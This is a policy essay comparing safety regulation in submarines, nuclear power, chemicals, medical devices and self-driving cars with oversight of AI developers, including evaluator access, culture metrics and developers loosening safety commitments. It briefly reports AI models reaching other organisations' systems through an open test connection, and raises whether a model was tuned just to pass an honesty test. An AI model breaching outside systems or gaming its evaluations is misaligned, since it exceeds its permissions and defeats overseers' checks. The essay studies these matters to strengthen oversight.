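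Two weeks later the FAA began returning some authority to Boeing. FAA inspectors had signed the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX since the MAX crashes, and had later taken over the 787 as well. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegation, because the FAA can compare the defects its inspectors find with those Boeing's find, and take the work back if Boeing's inspectors find suspiciously few. In its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), Boeing expresses confidence that it is "on the right path", but the comparison between weeks would be better evidence.

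### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

SUBSAFE has the best record of the three, but it is also the least like an AI company. The Navy buys every American submarine and writes the safety rules for all of them, so a shipyard that resents the rules can't sell to anyone else. A reviewer who delays a frontier model, by contrast, gives customers a reason to try a competitor's. Six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Navy lost Thresher and immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It did this despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union, but its admirals had no shareholders to answer to.

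Submarine designers and senior managers also routinely go to sea on a new boat's trials. Executives at AI developers take no comparable personal risk when they approve a launch.

SUBSAFE began during a rush, although submarines now change slowly, as people often point out. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy had five new designs and eleven yards building or repairing submarines around the time of Thresher. In the programme's first 11 years, the Navy changed the safety criterion 37 times, or about once every 109 days. AI developers release a major model about as often. But the physics of water pressure stayed the same, whereas each new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

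The most serious difference is that engineering review has a narrow scope. An inspector can test whether a pipe joint is strong enough, but not whether a model's goals are safe. A technical authority that had to certify a model as "safe" would spend its time arguing about what the word means, and would probably lose many of those arguments to people trying to meet a launch date.

### A technical authority at an AI developer

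A developer could start as the Navy did, with a few requirements that an engineer can check. These could cover whether test machines have any route to the public internet, whether the logs are complete, which permissions a model has inside the company, and who can copy its weights. Such requirements would not answer the hardest questions about alignment, but they would have covered the open connection through which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems.

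Suppose an engineer needs to connect a sealed test network to the internet for an afternoon to install software. Under a rule like the Navy's, the engineer signs a record before opening the connection, and someone from the technical authority tests the network after the connection closes. The scheduler will not start another test on that network until that person has signed too. Nobody has to persuade the head of research to delay testing, because the delay is automatic.

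Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that NASA's safety panel thinks any technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. Starliner is a reason to add direct access to evidence. An AI developer's technical authority should read the training logs and run its own tests instead of waiting for the project team's slides. It would need a guaranteed share of computing time for those tests, because research teams would otherwise be tempted to use that time themselves before a deadline.

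Reviewers' pay also has to be independent of the project, as the Boeing panel found. At an AI company this goes beyond salary and promotion, because staff often hold shares that could be worth far more than their wages. A reviewer who blocks a major release might reduce the value of their own shares. Paying reviewers in cash instead of shares would remove that conflict, but the company would have to offer a lot of cash to attract people who could earn shares by joining a research team.

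The Navy has struggled to staff its authority even without that competition. It hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 for a net gain of 300, because so many others left. Sullivan still told Congress he was worried about having enough engineers.

Reviewers find it easier to refuse approval when the organisation has another option. NASA could send a different capsule for its astronauts, and an AI developer can usually keep selling its previous model while it fixes the new one. The company could plan for this before training begins, so that executives don't have to work it out in the week of the launch.

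A chief executive could still overrule the technical authority. The company could require the executive to do so in writing and tell the board, and a law could add Braithwaite's duty to report the decision to a regulator. The chief executive could also abolish the office or move it under the head of research. NASA ended its independent assessment office with one memorandum, and the inspector general published an audit of the results ten years later. A law that requires a technical authority should therefore make a developer notify the regulator before cutting the office's budget, replacing its head or changing whom it reports to.

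## Does safety culture last without outside penalties?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that a company with a good safety culture won't want to abolish its technical authority, even though its chief executive can. Their best evidence comes from American nuclear power, where plant owners have inspected one another since soon after the Three Mile Island accident.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

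On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the owners of American nuclear power plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run one of these plants has belonged to it continuously.

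In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits this self-regulation with surprising success. Officials told Rees that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, every company had reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power.

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. Each team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO matched industry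 salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts that government agencies face.

INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5 and never shows the grades to the public. At a yearly conference, its president took the chief executives into a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade immediately.

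A bad grade also costs money. The plants' owners insure their property through a mutual company that charges less for sites with good INPO grades. The insurer also requires plants to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a member that won't cooperate. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says this had never been necessary, but that a suspended company would struggle to get insurance. Because federal rules require plants to carry insurance, suspension could threaten a plant's right to operate.

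Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to active chief executives and tough private reviews rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a difficult case for that view. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote letters, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, which helped to force out several top executives.

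The nuclear industry's record improved a great deal. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63 per cent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The improvement also paid for itself, since a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity. An AI developer that postpones a launch to fix a fault usually gets no comparable reward.

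Even in nuclear power, a shared reputation doesn't lead every company to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO reports little communication with some new reactor companies, many of them designing very small reactors. An accident at one of these companies would hurt the established ones too, but INPO can't threaten to expel a company that hasn't joined.

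### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

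GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, explains how the NRC missed the damage. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material. They didn't realise what these signs meant and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. The agency also rated the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it inspected the plant less.

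The NRC had a chance to find the hole sooner. After cracks appeared at another plant, it asked operators to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in late March. NRC staff drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until mid-February. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, according to GAO, yet still above the level it normally accepted.

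INPO visited plants about every two years, so its inspectors had probably been to Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn enough from earlier problems elsewhere. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO privately warned its members that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem. The public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked it to the *New York Times*.

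Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. In 2006 its operator paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. The threat of such penalties had not kept the plant's safety culture healthy, perhaps because its managers had little reason to expect anyone to find the damage.

### How the regulator judges culture now

After Davis-Besse, the NRC added safety culture to its inspections. It lists ten traits of a good culture, such as prompt correction of problems and staff who can raise concerns without fear. But NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, explains that no rule requires plants to assess their culture routinely. They do so voluntarily, and the NRC asks for more only as their performance gets worse:

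| Plant's performance | What the NRC does about culture |
|---|---|
| Normal | Asks whether weak culture was a significant cause of each fault it finds; may request a self-assessment if the same issue persists for 18 months |
| Slightly worse | Checks that the company considered culture when explaining the fault |
| Degraded | May request an independent assessment if the company overlooked the part culture played |
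| Repeatedly or widely degraded | Expects a third-party assessment, then makes its own |

Officials who start from something concrete, such as an unrepaired valve, don't have to argue about attitudes. But under this approach, a plant with hidden damage and a good record, as Davis-Besse had, would get the lightest treatment.

The NRC is now scaling back its oversight. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), inspectors will link each fault to a broad area of safety culture instead of a specific weakness. Several findings of low to moderate importance will no longer combine to put a plant in the "degraded" group. In March the commissioners approved changes that, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

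The agency points to 25 years of safe operation and says it can restore inspections if performance slips. That is a reasonable argument for spending less time on systems that rarely fail, but a weaker one for spending less time on culture, because inspectors who find fewer faults have fewer chances to ask what caused them. The NRC also looked less closely at Davis-Besse because the plant had a good record.

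### Promises without a penalty

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without inspections like INPO's or a similar link to insurance. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, as public opinion of the whole industry fell. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and nobody checked the assessments. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time researchers studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

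Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. About 130 firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

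Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members should therefore have had more room to improve, but King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster than non-members. Later research found, in several of its analyses, that air pollution from members' plants, adjusted for toxicity and output, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to other plants.

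Responsible Care covered emergency planning as well as emissions, but serious accidents are too rare to show whether emergency planning improved. The industry responded to the findings by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The emissions data don't support the Deepwater Horizon commission's view that peer pressure among executives had made Responsible Care work. INPO's chief executives also exerted peer pressure, but they had seen grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks in the plant.

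*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves, based on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

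Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, says the result shows that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists". This is encouraging for embedded evaluators, who can watch but not punish, although the regulators in the study could do both, so it doesn't show that watching works without the power to punish. Companies that report their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency also tend to report fairly minor ones, more often involving paperwork than emissions.

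Management-based regulation at least makes the planning compulsory. In 2007, the environmental economist Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that had required plants to plan how to reduce their pollution. She found that plants covered by these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other plants, but the difference faded after about six years. California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice take a similar approach, so their early results could look better than their later ones.

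### AI developers rewrite their promises

AI developers have some of the same reasons to police one another that nuclear companies had. A catastrophe at one would probably bring harsh rules for all, and there are few enough of them that their chief executives could meet in one room. But nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions in 1979, so they lost little by sharing lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see their most valuable secrets. The oil commission expected oil companies to have similar trouble with trade secrets and competition law. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear insurer.

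For now, each developer makes its own safety promises. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports how four developers handled promises that became inconvenient. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies, so the table also gives each company's explanation.

| Developer | Promise | What it did | Its explanation |
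|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | It couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misalignment to any model rated "High" for cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, with measures that it admitted might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was only for models that could also work alone for long periods |
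| Google | To run new tests when an update was materially better | Released an update that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, up from 31.1, and cited tests of the older model | It had also run extra tests, which confirmed the update was safe |
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |

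Unlike OpenAI, Google and xAI, Anthropic changed the promise itself, so outsiders could at least see what it had given up. The other three left readers to argue about what their rules meant.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a reason for the change other than competition. Under the old policy, he wrote, the company felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the abilities in question, because if a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

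This is a good argument against letting a company run a test that could halt its own business. Anthropic responded by removing the halt. It could instead have let someone else run the test, though pausing alone would still have been very costly. A law that made every developer pause at the same threshold would reduce that cost. But each company would still have a strong reason to report that its model was just below the threshold, so outsiders would have to run the test.

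California's law shows how a penalty can backfire when companies write their own rules. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards, and the more detailed policy remained voluntary.

None of this proves that safety culture at these companies got worse. A company can weaken a written rule while its engineers become more careful, and Anthropic gave METR much more access in the same year. But the companies did weaken some specific promises when keeping them became burdensome.

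### What leavers and graders can see

A company's employees know more about its habits than people who only read its policies. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, left a month later, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. More safety staff have since left AI companies, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026.

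When several people independently describe the same problem, it is probably real. But people who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than satisfied staff who stay. Silence is also unreliable evidence. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. An outside body could learn more by interviewing everyone who left a safety team, including those who left for better pay or a shorter commute.

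The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and five other developers got a D or slightly lower. The independent graders worked mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could compare what developers had promised and disclosed but couldn't see whether managers had recently ignored warnings. Two months after the index came out, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

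### Getting used to danger

Safety standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The phrase means that people come to accept a practice that breaks safety rules because they have done it many times without disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

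The shuttle had flown safely 24 times by then, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 per cent.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI developers face the same danger. They identify four causes, all of which they find in AI development: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence. A developer may take each launch without a catastrophe as proof that its tests work, even though the next model will be more capable.

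Barkett and colleagues' explanation doesn't require anyone to be reckless or dishonest, so it is more plausible for companies full of people who worry about AI. It also means that hiring more of those people may not help. But Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often such conditions lead to disaster. Many companies may have worked under the same pressures for decades without an accident, and companies without accidents don't get investigated in the same detail.

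They also admit that the departures and revised policies could be signs of companies learning from experience. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether developers change their policies after new safety findings or after competitive events. Dates alone won't show which prompted a change. If four rivals each release a major model every 110 days, there is a launch about every 27 days on average, so almost any policy change will come soon after one. Researchers would also need to know whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and preferably what the company's staff wrote about it at the time.

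Anthropic's February revision looks more like a response to competition than to a safety finding, judging by what its leaders said. But it is only one revision, and a company could have learned Karnofsky's point about distorted tests from experience.

### How to measure a culture, and how to cheat

To check whether a developer's safety culture is slipping, an official could start with a staff survey, one of the indicators the EU Code suggests. Surveys are cheap and show trends, and the NRC has used anonymous ones on its own staff since 1998. But an average can hide problems among the people who matter most. At a developer with 3,000 employees, 60 of whom work on safety, 98 per cent of staff could report a healthy culture even if all 60 were afraid to raise concerns. Managers can also improve the score by telling staff that a bad result would help a competitor.

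Interviewers can ask for examples and notice when several people give the same rehearsed answer, but they still depend on their own judgement. INPO's inspectors give chief executives comments that INPO calls "often intuitive", to raise problems before they affect the plant's performance. A chief executive who trusts the inspectors may act on a hunch, but a regulator would struggle to defend a fine based on one in court.

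Reports of near misses measure danger more directly, but an increase in them is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 20 of them. The next year it has only 60, but staff trust the system more and report half. Reports rise from 20 to 30 even though the company has become safer. Managers can also lower the count by punishing people who report, or raise it by rewarding staff for reporting trivial incidents. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting system, which removes much of the fear of reporting but makes it harder to ask follow-up questions.

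Companies also measure injuries rather than the risk of a major accident, because injuries are easier to count. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, had repeatedly found companies watching their injury rates while neglecting the equipment that prevents explosions. The Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work, and executives were on board to celebrate that record the day it exploded and killed 11 people. The low rate of slips and falls was little evidence that the well was under control.

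AI developers could make a similar mistake with test scores. After the coding model that exceeded its 50 per cent limit on lying, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. The score alone can't show whether the model was more honest or xAI had adjusted it until it passed, but testing it on questions xAI had never seen might.

The Chemical Safety Board's investigators preferred to measure whether companies checked their critical safety equipment on time and how they responded to warning signs. An AI developer could similarly record how long serious faults stay open, how many monitoring alarms staff investigate, and how often a failed safety test delays a launch. These figures show what staff do when safety conflicts with other goals, whereas a survey shows only what they say they do. Managers can falsify these figures too, by marking faults as fixed when they aren't. An inspector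 can catch that by choosing 20 closed reports at random and checking whether the faults are still there.

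## Can review keep up with a fast-moving technology?

An inspector who returns to check an AI developer's repairs to a model may find that the company has already replaced it. Regulators of medical software and self-driving cars have the same problem, because companies can update those products overnight. These regulators have been working on it for about ten years, and AI regulators can learn from some of their failed attempts.

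### Approving the company instead of the product

American law on medical devices dates from 1976, when most devices were physical objects. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A company that changes its device afterwards often has to apply again. This process works better for an artificial hip than for software that its developer could fix every week.

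In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot programme called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. The FDA would judge whether a company was good at making software and, if so, ask it for less information about each product. More than 100 companies expressed interest. The FDA chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and a few start-ups, and they agreed to host site visits and share the measures they used to develop and test software.

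The programme had four components:

1. In an excellence appraisal, officials would judge the company's "culture of quality" from how it built software, protected patients and handled security.
2. In a review determination, they would decide how much checking a particular product needed.
3. In a streamlined review, they would check that product, concentrating on what the appraisal could not have told them.
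4. After the product went on sale, the company would keep sending data on how well it worked.

The FDA began with mock appraisals, at first three or four days of discussions at the company. It then asked companies to send evidence in advance, partly because of the pandemic, according to the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020). Officials collected 250 indicators and metrics that companies or researchers used, such as the number of defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. They learned more from figures showing that a process worked than from the written procedure for it.

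Officials also re-reviewed applications that the agency had already decided, with some of the software paperwork hidden and information from an appraisal in its place, to see whether they would reach the same decisions. How much of the hidden paperwork they needed varied from case to case. Short summaries of an appraisal were less useful than either a full report or a plain statement that the company had passed, because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. A minister who receives a two-page summary of an AI audit could have the same trouble.

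### Why the FDA gave up

The pilot ended in September 2022 without approving any products, and every product in it still went through ordinary review. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law.

The FDA's experiment had nine participants because a federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The FDA had also decided to test the idea only on new types of device with no approved equivalent, and the nine companies produced few of those. When the agency approves such a device, it sets conditions that also apply to similar devices from other makers, so it could not have confined the experiment to the volunteers. It also could not make the volunteers provide more than the law already required. They gave a good deal of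 information anyway, but in forms that were hard to compare.

Silverman, who used to run the FDA's device compliance office, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more support from Congress. Silverman is probably right that a new law would remove most of these obstacles, but it would not change the pilot's most important finding. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for riskier and novel ones.

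The pilot also could not show whether an appraisal would catch a bad company, because the FDA had chosen participants partly for their record of quality. The first appraisals had no criteria set in advance, so their results were too vague to base a decision on.

This is a problem for Ball's proposal to certify whole AI companies instead of individual models, because a frontier model is novel almost by definition and may be dangerous in ways its predecessor was not. The FDA's evidence suggests that a well-run developer should have to submit less paperwork about its general methods, but that someone should still test each model.

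### Approving changes in advance

Congress did not enact Pre-Cert, but in December 2022 it gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, a narrower idea that the agency had proposed in 2019. A company submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what might go wrong. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

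Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's makers updated it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original product. The plan allowed them to retrain the program, but the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The final test could not include any patients whose scans they had used for training. Before release, they also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

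The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, although a company that departs from its own approved plan can lose the plan's benefit.

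Few companies have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7 per cent) had a change plan. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a later study by Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers of AI devices were not using the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". The 2024 figure is a little unfair, since the final guidance only came out that December. But some companies may not know what they will want to change.

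An AI developer could use a change plan for its frequent small updates. The plan might let the developer retrain a filter or correct a model's tone, as long as the model gained no new permissions and its scores on dangerous tasks stayed within a stated range. Google's update that more than doubled its model's score on a reasoning test would have fallen outside any sensible range.

A plan like this would not work for a new generation of models. Fibresolve's makers knew what their program was for and could compare its answers with patients' diagnoses. Nobody can list in advance what a much larger model will be able to do, so its developer could not specify the changes it wanted approved.

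### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on a phone. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

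The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the collision, according to Fortune (2019). The company was evidently able to fix the fault, but did so only after her death.

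The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

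The board also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Uber had moved test cars there in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. A patchwork of state AI laws is expensive, as its opponents say, but it also means a company can choose the state with the least scrutiny.

In its letter to the federal road safety agency, the NTSB called for safety risk management requirements for tests on public roads. At the time, the agency only invited companies to publish safety assessments. The NTSB could not impose the requirements itself, because it can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules.

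### What road regulators ask for now

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that mentions no particular technology. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, including after software updates. Withholding safety information from officials, or giving them false information, can be a crime. The act leaves most of the detail to later regulations. Ministers plan to use these to require a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to find and control risks and check that the controls work. The government has been aiming to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

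California finished a major revision of its rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Applicants also need a safety case that covers the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate it. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), describes the revised rules as more rigorous for every manufacturer, even though they also open the state's roads to self-driving trucks.

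The mileage minimum is the easiest of these requirements to enforce, but by itself it proves very little. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A self-driving system ten times as deadly would kill someone about every 8 million miles, so it would have a better than 99 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a death. The test can expose a car that constantly needs a human to take over. To judge the risk of rare disasters, officials have to rely on the safety case, as they would with AI.

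The new rules also expand crash reporting and require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). AI laws have no equivalent of the mileage requirement. If a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 15 the next, officials can't tell whether its models became more dangerous. If the models worked by themselves for one million hours in the first year and three million in the second, incidents per hour fell by half.

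California's motor vehicle department (the DMV) can now also limit a company's fleet size, speed or area, or keep its driverless cars off the road in bad weather. Officials are more likely to use powers like these than one that would close a business. An AI regulator could similarly limit what a model may do inside the company, or how many customers can use it, while the developer fixes a fault.

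An earlier case suggests that officials can catch and penalize a company for misreporting safety information without understanding its software. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

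Car regulators have a large advantage over AI regulators because they can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent human driver, and crashes are common enough to count. AI regulators have no comparable human standard for a model that might help build its own successor.

### Releases, reviews and rules

METR publishes a summary of its pre-release tests at about the time Anthropic releases each model, so the summaries' dates approximate the release dates. They are 9 June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, 1 September for Mythos 5.1 and 22 September for Opus 5.5. The table compares the intervals between these dates with the time reviewers and lawmakers took.

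| What happened | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| METR had access to test Mythos 5.1, and later Opus 5.5 | 10 business days each | About 14 |
| Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 1 to 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| METR's initial agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins | 8 weeks | 56 |
| METR's embedded assessment of Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | 78 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 9 June to 1 September 2026 | 84 |
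| From the state of the models METR reviewed to its published review | 15 July to 5 November 2026 | 113 |
| SB 53, from introduction to signature | 7 January to 29 September 2025 | 265 |
| EU Code, from first meeting to publication | 30 September 2024 to 10 July 2025 | 283 |

Anthropic released two models during METR's embedded assessment, and both were out by the time METR published its review of the models that existed on 15 July. The study of four companies had a similar delay. METR examined their AI agents until 16 March and reported in May.

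Lawmakers were much slower. The two gaps between Anthropic's releases average about 52 days, and at that pace a developer would release five models in the time California or the EU took to write its rules. At the 110-day interval that Gomez and colleagues cite, it would release two or three. These figures exclude the failed bill that preceded SB 53 and the year between the EU's duties taking effect and the AI Office gaining the power to enforce them.

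The comparison makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because Mythos 5.1 was an update, not a new generation. Reviews can also overlap. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. To finish by 22 September, a team testing Opus 5.5 would have had to start a week before Mythos 5.1 came out. This overlap would require a second team, which is a serious problem given the shortage of evaluators, but it would not necessarily delay the release.

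An 11-week assessment can't come before every release. It can examine things that change more slowly, as the annual audits that Gomez and colleagues propose would, while a shorter test covers each new model.

Lawmakers can also slow releases. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would be about long enough for a study like METR's. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, which would be too short for such a study.

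### Rules that last and rules that wear out

A law that takes nine months to write can still work if it doesn't depend on details that change every two months. For example, a duty to report break-ins applies to any model, including future ones, but a requirement to pass a particular test may be useless by the time it takes effect.

| Duty | Does it survive a new model? | What can still go wrong |
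|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and revise a safety plan | Yes | The company writes a vague plan |
| Report incidents and how much the models are used | Yes | A new kind of incident falls outside the definition |
| Give reviewers access to staff, logs and unfinished models | Yes | The company narrows the access, unless the law sets its terms |
| Score below a fixed limit on a named test | Rarely for long | Models outgrow the test, or developers train for it |
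| Follow extra rules above a fixed amount of computing | Only until methods improve | A dangerous model falls below the line |

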